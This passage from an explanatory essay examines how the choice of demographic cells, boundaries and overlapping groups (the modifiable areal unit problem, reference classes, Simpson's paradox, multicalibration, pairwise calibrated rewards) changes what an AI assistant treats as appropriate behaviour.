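Setting has practical advantages over all of these. A developer often knows whether an assistant is running in a workplace tool or a comedy app without learning anything about the user, so the ecological fallacy is less of a concern. Role is harder to determine, because the assistant may have to infer from the conversation whether a user is writing as a manager or as a friend. None of the text-rating studies described here varied the setting or the speakers' roles while keeping the words the same, so they can't show whether these predict judgments better than demographics do. The 90-society survey by Eriksson and colleagues did vary the situation, but it covered everyday behavior, not an assistant's replies.

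A developer can fill this gap with relatively few people by having each person judge the same answer in several settings. In the running example, each person considers only one setting, and comparing 20 people asked about work with 20 others asked about friends gives a difference with a standard error of 15.8 points. If the same 20 people judge both settings and their two judgments correlate at 0.5, the standard error falls to 11.2 points, because each person's general strictness cancels out.

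## How cell boundaries change which behavior counts as appropriate

After choosing attributes, a developer has to decide where one category ends and the next begins. Age, for example, has no natural breaks. Moving a boundary can change what an assistant treats as appropriate for someone, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

### One survey, several verdicts

Suppose an assistant asks for permission to read a user's calendar and the user ignores the request. A developer wants to know whether the assistant may ask again. Four age bands of equal size approve of a second request at these rates:

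| 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Suppose these are the true shares, with no sampling error. The developer wants only two cells and again requires 60 percent approval. With a boundary at 35, a 30-year-old is in a cell with (80 + 50) / 2 = 65 percent approval, so the assistant may ask again. With a boundary at 25, the same person is in a cell with (50 + 50 + 30) / 3 = 43 percent approval, so the assistant may not.

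| Boundaries | Approval in each cell | Second request to a 30-year-old? | Adults who can get one | Adults treated as they think appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | No | 0% | 47.5% |
| 25 | 80%, 43% | No | 25% | 62.5% |
| 35 | 65%, 40% | Yes | 50% | 62.5% |
| 50 | 60%, 30% | Yes | 75% | 62.5% |
| 25, 35 and 50 | 80%, 50%, 50%, 30% | No | 25% | 62.5% |

The last column counts the people who approve of second requests and can get them, plus the people who disapprove and can't. This total is the same for every boundary because the two middle bands are evenly split, so half their members will be displeased whatever the assistant does. The developer therefore can't find the right boundary by counting satisfied users. A company that profits from repeated requests could set the boundary at 50 and expose three quarters of adults to them without misreporting any answers.

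The cell with 65 percent approval passes only because approval is so high among people under 25. In the 30-year-old's own band, 25 to 34, approval is 50 percent. Keeping all four bands avoids this error, but that band may also combine groups that differ, and the developer could divide it further. Four ordered bands allow 8 partitions into unbroken age ranges, and twelve bands allow 2,048.

### The modifiable areal unit problem

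Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*, in which results depend on how the areas are drawn. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem*, traces early findings to Gehlke and Biehl in 1934 and the name to Openshaw and Taylor in 1979. One part of the problem is the *scale effect*, a change in results when areas become larger or smaller. In one of Wong's examples, the correlation between the numbers of white and elderly residents is 0.28 across small census areas and 0.32 across larger ones. The other part is the *zoning effect*, a change in results when the borders move but the number of areas stays the same. Moving the age boundary from 25 to 35 is the same kind of change.

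The zoning effect can create a relationship where none exists. Suppose a city has four districts with equal populations:

| District | Residents under 35 | Residents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 50% | 50% |
| Northeast | 30% | 70% |
| Southwest | 30% | 30% |
| Southeast | 10% | 50% |

Across the four districts, the correlation between youth and approval is zero. If we merge the districts into a northern and a southern zone, the north is 40 percent young with 60 percent approval and the south is 20 percent young with 40 percent approval, so the younger zone is more permissive. If we merge them into a western and an eastern zone instead, the west is 40 percent young with 40 percent approval and the east is 20 percent young with 60 percent approval, so the younger zone is less permissive.

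Stan Openshaw demonstrated the effect in the 1970s with the 99 counties of Iowa. The correlation between a county's Republican vote in 1968 and its share of residents over 65 was 0.35, but it changed substantially when he combined the counties into larger zones in thousands of ways. Repeating the experiment with slightly different data and 1,000 random maps of six connected zones gives correlations from −0.36 to 0.99.

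Some dramatic examples overstate the problem. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, correlated population density with the Democratic vote in each American state, using units from small towns to congressional districts. The correlations ranged from almost perfectly negative in Idaho's congressional districts to almost perfectly positive in Minnesota's and Louisiana's. But Idaho has only two congressional districts, and with two points a correlation is always −1 or +1 unless one variable is constant. Their simulations are better evidence. In one set, nearly a third of the comparisons between two maps gave inconsistent regression results, although the inconsistency was always in statistical significance.

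Alignment targets depend more on cell averages than on correlations, but applying a threshold to those averages makes the result sensitive to cell borders too. In *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data*, Openshaw and Alvanides mapped unemployment in the Leeds–Bradford area of England, first in 2,315 small census districts and then in 63 wards. Some pockets of high unemployment vanished from the ward map, while other places looked worse. They attribute this to the combination of averaging and the percentage ranges used to color the map. When they drew 63 different zones with roughly equal workforces, one or two new areas of high unemployment appeared. The 60 percent rule similarly sorts cells into two categories, so a small change in a cell's average can move it from one to the other.

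Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. Individual records guard against the ecological fallacy, but a developer with every respondent's exact age and answer can calculate approval for any partition and still has to choose one. Lee and colleagues therefore call the problem theoretical and recommend justifying the chosen units by how the process under study works, so a study of city policing, for example, should use the areas that police forces cover. They also warn that smaller units are not automatically more valid, because they can introduce artificial variation and are more vulnerable to errors in people's recorded locations.

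### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability reach the same difficulty by starting with a person instead of a map. A *reference class* is a group whose frequencies someone uses to estimate a probability for one of its members. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define the problem roughly as follows. A person belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and

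$$\Pr(F \mid S_1) \neq \Pr(F \mid S_2)$$

where F is the property to predict. The 30-year-old fits this definition exactly. "Under 35" and "25 or over" both include this person, neither class contains the other, and approval is 65 percent in one and 43 percent in the other.

Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with a variant of a puzzle that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, 10 paid for admission. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The probability that he did not pay is 99 percent if we treat him as an attendee, 10 percent as a former Boy Scout and 33 percent as a Canadian.

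Taken literally, these numbers imply that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but there were only ten payers, so one of them must belong to both groups, as Alfred does. If there were eleven payers, Alfred might or might not have paid, and the frequencies would not show which class to use.

Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its classic treatment, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That favors the band from 25 to 34, with 50 percent approval, over either of the wider cells. But whether the statistics are reliable depends on how many people the developer recruited. With a small survey, the developer might have to use everyone under 35 and would allow the second request. A larger survey would make the narrower band usable and change the answer, even though no one had changed their mind. If two narrow classes conflict and there are no data on their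 overlap, Reichenbach's only remedy was to collect those data.

Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, and that conditional probabilities are the fundamental ones. On this view, both figures for the 30-year-old are correct. Approval is 65 percent given that a person is under 35, and 43 percent given that a person is 25 or over. There need not also be a correct unconditional figure for that person.

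Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions for many people at once. If two models disagree substantially about a large group, a researcher can collect outcomes for that group and show that at least one model is wrong. For example, models fitted to the two partitions predict 65 and 43 percent approval among people aged 25 to 34, and asking more of them would show that the true figure is 50. The developer could then correct both predictions. Using overlapping groups provides a systematic way to make such corrections. But the method needs enough people in the region of disagreement, so it can't determine which prediction is right for one person or a very small group. It also can't determine how much approval should be required.

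### Simpson's paradox

Merging cells can reverse a comparison between groups, an effect called *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose a developer asks 100 people under 35 and 100 older people whether a blunt answer is appropriate. Most of the younger people judge an answer given at work, and most of the older people judge one given among friends.

| | At work | Among friends | Both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
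| Under 35 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |
| 35 and over | 6 of 20 (30%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |

Younger people are more permissive in each setting, but older people appear more permissive overall because more of them judged the more relaxed setting. If the developer merges the settings and applies the 60 percent rule, the assistant will be blunt only with older people. Keeping the settings separate would allow bluntness among friends but not at work, for both age groups.

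An assistant that knows the setting should use the separate figures. If it doesn't know the setting, the right combined figure depends on how often each group uses the assistant in each setting, which may differ from the survey. Splitting the data is not always the right response to a reversal, because dividing it by another attribute could reverse the comparison again. To justify a split, the developer needs a reason to think the attribute affects the judgment.

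### Seven raters called "Other"

In their chatbot safety study, Homan and colleagues merged seven raters into a racial category called "Other" to protect their anonymity. Four were Middle Eastern or North African, two preferred not to report their race, and one identified as Other. The researchers estimated that this group was 2.6 times more likely than White raters not to call a reply safe, and described the difference as robust.

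The estimate is weaker than that description suggests. The 2.6 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.89 to 8.28, which includes 1, the value for no difference. It comes from a model that lets the effect of race vary with gender and education, so it applies to that model's baseline group, men with a college education. At most a few of the seven raters can belong to that group. In the model without these interactions, the odds ratio falls to 1.67.

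Even a precise estimate would be hard to use, because the seven raters have little in common apart from the category. The four Middle Eastern or North African raters might be especially cautious, or the high figure might come from the other three, so a developer couldn't sensibly apply the estimate to a Lebanese user or to someone who declined to state their race. People who gave no race also ended up on both sides of the category's boundary, because the study treated 44 other raters as having no recorded race.

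Openshaw and Alvanides describe the same trade-off in maps, where aggregation protects personal data but changes the objects that researchers can study. In a small study, a published result for one Middle Eastern rater might identify that person. Researchers could instead use the seven raters when estimating effects common to everyone and publish no separate result for "Other."

Ordinary categories can combine groups that differ just as much. In the same study, South Asian raters had 3.1 times the odds White raters had of not calling a reply safe, while East Asian raters had only 0.53 times those odds. Many American surveys would put both groups in a single "Asian" category. Averaging the two effects on the logarithmic scale, weighted by the 46 South Asian and 24 East Asian raters, gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, which describes neither group. If this gap partly reflects the difference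 between Indian and American raters, race may be the wrong boundary.

A cell's label can also misdescribe its members, as with the "teenage" synthetic respondents who were all nineteen. So developers should check who is in a cell before attributing its average to the group it is named after.

### What is common and what is appropriate

How common a behavior is, how many people approve of it, and whether it is appropriate are different questions. For example, interrupting may be common in an office where most people resent it. A developer who applies the 60 percent rule assumes that enough approval makes a behavior appropriate.

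Leibo and colleagues connect appropriateness to *sanctions*, words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. In their theory, a behavior is a norm among strangers when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative. An approval rate is only indirect evidence of that pattern. If 65 percent of people don't mind a second request but the other 35 percent would complain angrily, people may learn not to ask twice. A survey could measure sanctions more directly by asking raters whether they would object and whether they expect others to object.

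If norms depend on sanctions, many demographic cells have no norms of their own. Colleagues in an office and members of an online forum correct one another's behavior, but people aged 25 to 34 do not do this as a group. Leibo and colleagues point out that a forum's moderators enforce what is appropriate there, partly through written rules and partly through a shared sense of how members have handled disruptions before. A cell drawn around a forum therefore matches a group that maintains its own norms, while a cutoff at age 35 may only divide the data. Age can still matter where generations hold each other to different standards.

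According to Leibo and colleagues, what is appropriate between friends and family depends on the history of the particular people, as when friends take turns paying for dinner. By analogy, if an assistant has worked with someone for a year, that person's reaction to earlier second requests is probably a better guide than any cell average.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) emphasizes that appropriate conduct also depends on who people take the actor to be and on the actor's role. A user might welcome a second request from a colleague but resent one from software. Cells usually describe the people judging the conduct, so the survey question has to specify who is acting.

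None of this shows that an assistant should follow every norm it can identify. Leibo and colleagues say that what counts as appropriate is often arbitrary, and they acknowledge that appropriateness can stabilize bad behavior. Their theory mainly explains how norms work, so a developer needs further reasons to decide which ones an assistant should follow.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* offers such reasons for privacy. It describes a flow of information by the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer. A flow is appropriate if it respects the norms of its context. A patient may tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor may not tell the patient's employer. Nissenbaum presumes that established norms should stand, but allows a new practice to replace them if it better serves the values and purposes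 of the context.

This test could override a cell's approval rate when an assistant has access to medical messages. Even if 65 percent of people under 35 approved of sending diagnoses to employers, the practice could discourage patients from being honest with their doctors and so defeat the purpose of medical care. Contexts also provide more meaningful boundaries than age bands, although they can overlap. A company doctor works in both health care and employment, so deciding which norms apply is another reference class problem.

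### Who draws the boundaries

Developers often inherit their categories from census offices and polling organizations, which designed them for other purposes. Political scientists also inherit their units. Lee and colleagues reviewed five years of a leading journal and found 124 articles that used areas such as counties or districts. They could identify a plausible alternative unit for 53 of these articles, few of which addressed the choice of unit.

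A developer that draws its own boundaries can adapt them to the purpose, but it also has an interest in the result. The company that profits from second requests could try all eight partitions and report only one that suits it. To prevent this, it could publish its boundaries and its reasons for them before looking at the answers, or let an outside body choose them. Reporting the result under several reasonable partitions would also show readers how much the result depends on the choice of partition.

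People could also help define their own cells. Lee and colleagues describe research in which residents mark the boundaries of their neighborhoods, because people perceive and use the same space differently. An assistant could similarly ask users which community's standards they want it to follow in a given setting. This respects people who don't fit the standard categories, but some users would choose whichever community permits what they want.

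Some boundaries exist to protect people. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would follow different rules for users under 18, such as refusing flirtatious conversation, and would also apply those rules when it was unsure of a user's age. Such a rule should not depend on whether 60 percent of sixteen-year-olds approve of flirting with a chatbot. The line at 18 is arbitrary for people close to it, because nobody matures overnight. But it is public, many laws already use it, and a company can't quietly move it to get a more convenient result.

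Age limits can also be set by product instead of by person. Leibo and colleagues observe that a chatbot in a computer game rated for adults should behave differently from one in a game rated for everyone. The chatbot can use the game's rating to determine which rules apply without guessing anyone's age, although the rating doesn't stop a child from playing a game meant for adults.

### When a common standard should overrule a cell

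A standard that holds for everyone is different from the overall average. In the second request's example, the average is 52.5 percent and would change if young people made up more of the population. A rule against revealing someone's diagnosis without consent should not depend on how old the population is. It applies in every cell, even one where a large majority approves of revealing the diagnosis.

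The case for such a rule is strongest when people outside the cell bear the consequences. Suppose 80 percent of users in a cell would let an assistant read their partner's private messages. Their approval counts for little, because their partners are the ones who lose privacy. A similar argument applies inside a cell when the majority's preference would seriously harm a minority. The case is weaker for matters of tone, where a mistake usually causes only irritation.

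The main objection is that supposedly universal standards may only be the standards of whoever writes them. Leibo and colleagues are suspicious of efforts to align AI with one shared objective because one group may end up imposing its values on others. They think societies function despite deep disagreement about goals because they have ways of resolving conflict. This is a good reason to keep common standards few and to explain them publicly, but not to leave everything to cells, because the majority in each cell can impose its values too. For example, with the boundary at 35, more than a third of people in the younger cell disapprove of the second requests they would get.

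### For and against treating groups differently

The best argument for adapting behavior to groups is that an average can be wrong for nearly everyone. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* gives the example of smiling at strangers, which people may find warm in one society and rude or flirtatious in another. A single global rule would suit only one of these societies, usually the larger or more heavily sampled one.

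Where possible, it is usually better for the assistant to adapt to individuals by asking what they prefer or remembering how they reacted. But a new user has no history, people don't want to answer a questionnaire before every task, and some behavior affects people the assistant can't ask. The assistant therefore needs a starting assumption, and a group average may be more accurate than an overall average that mostly reflects people outside the group.

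Stereotyping is the most serious objection. Roth and Tolbert describe how a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the club, and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so she apparently inferred his role from his race. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. Roth and Tolbert conclude that she used the wrong reference class and would have judged better by his clothing.

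One reply is that the woman made a bad inference, and that an assistant should drop its assumptions about a group as soon as it has better evidence about the person. That would have prevented her mistake, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If nobody had worn a uniform, race might have been the most informative clue available, and Franklin could still reasonably have resented being treated as a servant because of it. An assumption's accuracy on average doesn't make up for the harm to someone it gets wrong, especially someone who meets the same assumption repeatedly. This concern is stronger for race than for a workplace setting, which has no comparable history of insult.

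Wu and Bodhwani consider group labels most defensible for defining and checking a reference population, not for assuming that its members share one view. They also recommend testing models on questions that different groups answer similarly, because a model that produces false differences there amplifies stereotypes. A developer who follows this advice would record users' race or age to find out whether the assistant serves some groups badly, but would not necessarily let those traits change the assistant's behavior.

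Another objection is that group rules treat similar people unequally. With a boundary at 35, the assistant may ask a 34-year-old twice but not a 35-year-old, though their opinions may be the same. Defenders of group rules can answer that a single rule also has unequal effects. A ban on second requests for all adults would match the views of 70 percent of people aged 50 or over but only 20 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Allowing second requests only for the youngest band would match the views of 80 percent of that group and change nothing for anyone else.

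The strength of this answer depends on what differs between groups. Different rules for reminders slightly inconvenience people near the boundary. If an assistant gave people over 50 less detailed medical information because their age group preferred short answers, those who wanted the details could be harmed without knowing that others had received more. Letting users see and change the assumption would reduce both problems. For most adults, the setting and the user's stated wishes are a better basis for varying behavior than demographic attributes, because they require fewer assumptions about the person.

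### What partial pooling does to a boundary

Partial pooling brings the estimates on either side of a boundary closer together, but mainly when data are scarce. Suppose the developer surveys 1,200 adults about the second request, pools two cells toward the overall average of 52.5 percent, and assumes τ is 8 points, as in the running example. With a boundary at 35, each cell has 600 people and ω is 0.94.

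| | Boundary at 35, 20 people per cell | Boundary at 35, 600 people per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Younger cell, after pooling | 56.7% | 64.2% |
| Older cell, after pooling | 48.3% | 40.8% |
| Step at the boundary | 8.5 points | 23.5 points |

These are averages over many possible surveys. Without pooling, the step between the two cells is 25 points. With 20 people per cell, pooling removes two thirds of the step and typically brings both cells below 60 percent, so the assistant usually asks nobody twice. With 600 people per cell, pooling leaves the step almost unchanged, and a 30-year-old can get a second request. If the developer had put the boundary at 25, the cell of people aged 25 or over would have 900 members and a pooled estimate of 43.7 percent, so the same person could not get a second request. The two partitions' estimates for that person still differ by about 20 points because partial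 pooling corrects for sampling error but not for where the developer puts the boundary.

Pooling also requires categories, because the developer has to decide which cells to pull toward which average. It can't repair a badly defined category either. It would move the estimate for the seven "Other" raters toward the average, but it wouldn't separate the four Middle Eastern or North African raters from the rest.

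A model that keeps all four bands, or treats age as continuous, does better. With about 300 people in each band, its estimate for people aged 25 to 34 would be close to the true 50 percent. If the model treats age as continuous and approval falls in a straight line from 80 percent at the middle of the youngest band to 50 percent at the middle of the next, the estimates have no step. But the 60 percent rule creates a boundary at about age 27, where the line crosses 60 percent. The developer no longer chooses that age directly, but it depends on the threshold and the shape of the curve, and people just above and below it still get different treatment.

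Only a gradual change in behavior would remove that step. The assistant could, for example, wait longer before asking again as approval falls. This works for reminders and bluntness, but not for sending a diagnosis to an employer, which the assistant either does or doesn't do.

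## Overlapping groups in place of one partition

A partition puts each person in exactly one cell, but a 30-year-old woman from the north belongs to many groups a developer might care about, such as women, northerners and northern women under 35. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) points out that training a separate model for each group fails when the groups overlap or are too numerous to list. The alternative is to fit one model and require it to be accurate on every group.

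### Passing on each attribute and failing on combinations

Suppose four equally large sets of respondents judge the blunt answer, with these true approval rates:

| | At work | Among friends |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30% | 70% |
| 35 and over | 70% | 30% |

A model that predicts 50 percent for everyone is exactly right on average for each age group and for each setting, but it is wrong by 20 points for each combination of age group and setting. A developer who checks one attribute at a time will miss this error.

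*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. In the paper's example, a classifier accepts only Black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women or white men. A company could do this on purpose, but Kearns and colleagues report that standard learning methods produce similar violations on real data by accident.

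They propose checking a very large collection of groups, including combinations of attributes. For each group g, let α be its share of the population and β the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The classifier passes if α × β ≤ γ for every group in the collection. Multiplying by α prevents noise in tiny groups from making every classifier fail, but it also leaves those groups unprotected. If γ is 0.01, a group with 10 percent of the population may differ from the overall rate by up to 10 points, and a group with 1 percent may differ by any amount.

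With d yes-or-no attributes, the data needed to check all their combinations grow only in proportion to d. The computation is harder, because no known method finds the worst-treated group quickly in every case. Kearns and colleagues therefore searched with ordinary regression. They predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high violent crime, and checked false alarms across groups defined by 18 attributes, mostly racial. The error rate ranged from about 21 percent with no measured unfairness to 12 percent with an unfairness of 0.025, compared with 30 percent for always predicting low crime. At an unfairness of 0.025, if a group's low-crime communities make up 10 percent of the data, their false alarm rate could be 25 points from the average. These results come from the data used for fitting, so they don't show how fair the models would be on new communities.

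A developer who wants to respect real differences in approval should aim for accurate predictions for each group, not equal rates across groups. If older people object to bluntness more often, the model's predictions should differ by age.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a standard of this kind. Let p(x) be the predicted probability that a person with attributes and setting x approves. The predictor is calibrated on a group if, among members with a prediction of 70 percent, about 70 percent approve, and likewise at every other level. It is *multicalibrated* if this holds for every group g in a chosen collection C:

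$$\big|\,E[\,y - v \mid x \in g,\; p(x)=v\,]\,\big| \le \alpha \qquad \text{for all } g \in C \text{ and all } v$$

Here α is the tolerance, and the definition exempts a fraction α of each group, so that levels with very few people don't count.

The condition on levels matters because a model can get a group's average right while treating its members arbitrarily. If every member has a 50 percent chance of approving, a model could predict 100 percent for half of them and 0 percent for the rest and still get the average right. *Multiaccuracy*, the weaker standard, requires only correct group averages.

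Calibration on a large group isn't enough either. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that gives every member of a poor community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated for the community but hurts the members who would repay. If the recorded data can identify those members, adding them to the collection as a separate group forces the lender to distinguish them.

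### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reach multicalibration by repeated correction:

1. Start with any predictions, such as 50 percent for everyone or the output of an existing model.
2. Take a group from the collection and, within it, the people whose predictions fall in one narrow range.
3. Compare their average prediction with the share who approve. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift their predictions by the gap.
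4. Repeat until no group and range has a gap above the tolerance.

A simpler version skips the ranges and corrects whole groups, but it achieves only multiaccuracy. The example below uses the simpler version first and then the full one. The four cells are the same size, and the collection contains only four groups: under 35, 35 and over, work, and friends.

| | True approval | Start | After correcting age | After correcting setting | After checking levels |
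|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35, work | 40% | 50% | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| Under 35, friends | 80% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 35 and over, work | 30% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| 35 and over, friends | 50% | 50% | 40% | 55% | 50% |

The first correction raises predictions for younger people by 10 points, to match their average approval rate of 60 percent, and lowers those for older people by 10. The second lowers predictions for work and raises those for friends, both by 15 points. All four group averages are now right, but every cell is still 5 points off, as in a regression with only main effects. Younger people with a prediction of 45 percent, for example, approve at only 40 percent. The full version then corrects this gap and the remaining ones in the same way.

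Each correction lowers the average squared error by the share of people corrected times the square of the gap. In the table, the error falls from 350 squared points to 250, then 25, then 0. Since it can't fall below zero, the process must end. For the same reason, multicalibrating an existing model barely reduces its accuracy.

The collection contained no group that combined age and setting. The level checks separated the cells only because their predictions already differed. In the gerrymandering example, where every prediction is 50 percent, the algorithm would find nothing to correct. Adding the single group "under 35, at work" would be enough to fix all four cells. That group's prediction would drop to 30 percent. The other younger respondents would then be the only ones under 35 still predicted at 50 percent, so the algorithm could detect that 70 percent of them approve. It would correct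 the other two cells in the same way.

In the earlier example of an assistant's second request, the groups "under 35" and "25 or over" give the correct prediction of 50 percent for the 30-year-old. But they also give 40 percent for everyone aged 35 or over, when the true rate is 50 percent for people aged 35 to 49 and 30 percent for those aged 50 and over, because neither group separates these two age ranges.

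### How much data the guarantee needs

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a sample of about this size is enough, up to a constant:

$$n \approx \frac{\log |C|}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}}$$

Here |C| is the number of groups and γ is now the smallest group's share of the population. The number of groups has little effect on the bound, because each respondent counts in many groups and the chance of badly misjudging any one group falls exponentially as the sample grows. Going from 60 groups to 3,600 only doubles the bound. Halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45.

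Finer groups are usually smaller too, so the bound can grow much faster than the logarithm of the number of groups. If a developer replaces 60 equal cells with 3,600, the bound grows more than 900-fold, almost entirely because each cell is one-sixtieth as large.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the best possible method needs on the order of 1/ε³ respondents to reach average error ε, compared with 1/ε² for calibration on the whole population. Halving the error therefore takes eight times the data instead of four. The number of respondents again grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, as in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026). For a small fixed collection of groups, on the order of 1/ε² respondents is enough, because G overlapping groups divide people into at most 2^G cells (1,024 for ten groups) and a developer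 can estimate each cell directly.

This ε limits each group's error multiplied by the group's share of the population, a weighting similar to the one Kearns and colleagues use. An ε of one percentage point would allow an average error of 60 points in a group that makes up a sixtieth of the population.

### Estimates for populations not yet chosen

A developer may not know the target population when collecting judgments. An assistant built for offices may later spread to students, for example. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, showed that groups chosen to prevent unfair errors can also prepare a model for such changes. (This is Michael Kim, a coauthor of the original multicalibration paper, and not the author of the Korean survey study.)

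The usual method is *propensity score reweighting*. It uses the same kind of weight as poststratification, written w(x), but estimates it with a regression instead of counting cells. Every new target requires a new set of weights. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a predictor p to the sample once and average its predictions over the people in any target. If people with the same x answer alike in both populations, the error of that average is

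$$E_{\text{target}}[\,y - p(x)\,] = E_{\text{sample}}[\,w(x)\,(y - p(x))\,]$$

The right side is the predictor's average error in the sample when each person counts w(x) times. If a predictor has no average error under any weighting in a collection, it therefore gives the right answer for every target that those weightings describe. Averaging over a single group is the special case in which w is constant inside the group and zero outside. Kim and colleagues call a predictor *universally adaptable* if its error in any target exceeds that of reweighting by at most a small amount. They prove that multiaccuracy is enough for this, with an extra error that depends on how well the collection approximates the true weights.

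They tested this on 15-year death rates, using one American health survey of 20,050 adults as the sample and another of 19,738 as the target. The overall rate was 27.7 percent in the sample and 17.6 percent in the target. The table gives absolute errors in percentage points, with averages over 12 groups defined by sex, age or race.

| Method | Whole target | Average of 12 groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
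| Sample average, unadjusted | 10.1 | 6.5 | 18.6 |
| Reweighting, one set of weights | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Reweighting, separate weights per group | – | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Random forest | 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Random forest fitted to reweighted data | 0.4 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Random forest, corrected for multiaccuracy | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The correction improved the random forest, a standard prediction method, in 11 of the 12 groups, without using any data from the target. Among people aged 18 to 24, though, the single set of weights predicted the death rate almost exactly, while the corrected forest predicted 4.0 percent when the true rate was 2.2 percent.

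A second test used Pew data on voting and made the difference between sample and target increasingly extreme. Corrections based on a form of linear regression stayed competitive with reweighting and varied less. Corrections based on decision trees did well when a tree described the difference between the populations, but made large errors when a logistic regression did. An analyst who picks the wrong collection of weightings therefore loses much of the protection against such differences. As with poststratification, no collection can correct for unrecorded differences.

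### Uses in language models

The first applications to language models dealt with false answers. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) used multicalibration to correct scores for how likely an answer is to be true. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) preferred multicalibration to calibrating each group separately because one request can belong to several groups. The method has since been used at large scale outside language models. *MCGrad* (2025) reports that its version improved a standard measure of prediction error for 88.7 percent of more than 120 models on a company's internal platform.

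Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case of subgroup errors canceling out. They predicted whether answers by Qwen3-8B, an open model, were correct, and calibrated the predictions by topic. For computer security answers with a predicted accuracy of 70 to 80 percent, the average prediction was 76.1 percent and actual accuracy was 74.7 percent. But accuracy was only 50.0 percent when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6 percent for the rest. Adding groups based on the reasoning reduced squared error by 4.5 to 15.0 percent on four benchmarks.

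Fedorova and colleagues distinguish groups that matter in their own right, such as medical questions, from groups that only help locate errors. The distinction is also useful for human judgments, where a developer might include education in the collection because it predicts mistakes, without owing graduates a separate guarantee.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) comes closest to preference data. It corrects language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges tend to favor longer answers or answers from their own model family. The correction reduced these biases on five benchmarks and made the judges more accurate. The paper also proves that explicitly naming a group keeps the judge's error for that group within the set tolerance. An unnamed group is protected only if the group or the judge's errors on it can be identified from the numerical representation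 of the text. Otherwise, a judge can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be off by as much as 50 points for that group.

In both studies, the groups are features of requests and answers. Neither model's input includes anything about the raters, so neither study tests whether the method protects a minority of them.

### A set of reward functions without group labels

Developers who have no information about raters can still try to preserve their disagreement. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with k reward functions that have weights $a_1, \dots, a_k$ summing to 1. If 57 percent of raters prefer the blunt answer, functions with a total weight of 0.57 should rank it higher. Writing p* for the raters' share, the set is ε-*pairwise calibrated* if

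$$E\Big[\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\mathbf{1}[\,r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\,] - p^*(x,y_1,y_2)\Big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

where the average runs over requests and pairs of answers. Each function can then train its own language model.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect set is computationally hard, but that a set of about 1/ε functions with error at most ε always exists. The second result resembles ordinary sampling. If we drew k raters at random and used their own reward functions, the expected squared error on a pair would be p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions are therefore enough for a typical error of 10 points. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a set.

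In practice, they trained the first function on the raters' shares, then trained each further function on the remaining error, readjusting the weights each time. They tested sets of up to eight functions on four datasets and compared them with the best possible single function that always sides with the majority. Two to four functions were enough to beat that single function on new requests in every dataset, and the gains leveled off at around six.

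Beating the majority function is easier than it sounds. Two exactly opposite functions with equal weight would learn nothing and predict 50 percent for every pair, but they would still beat it whenever the average majority is below 75 percent. The average majority was 63 percent in MultiPref and 74 percent in HelpSteer2. It was higher in PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR, but PersonalLLM's preferences came from models instead of people. Reddit TL;DR, with 3,217 pairs and an average majority of 84 percent, is therefore the best evidence that the method learns which pairs divide people. A single Bradley–Terry model might also do well if scored by its predicted probabilities.

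Even a perfectly calibrated set can't identify which raters disagree. Suppose half of all raters prefer bluntness at work and half prefer it among friends. The shares would be identical whether these were the same people or opposite halves of the population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of raters fit the same data, so they don't try to recover the true groups.

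### What a small group gets

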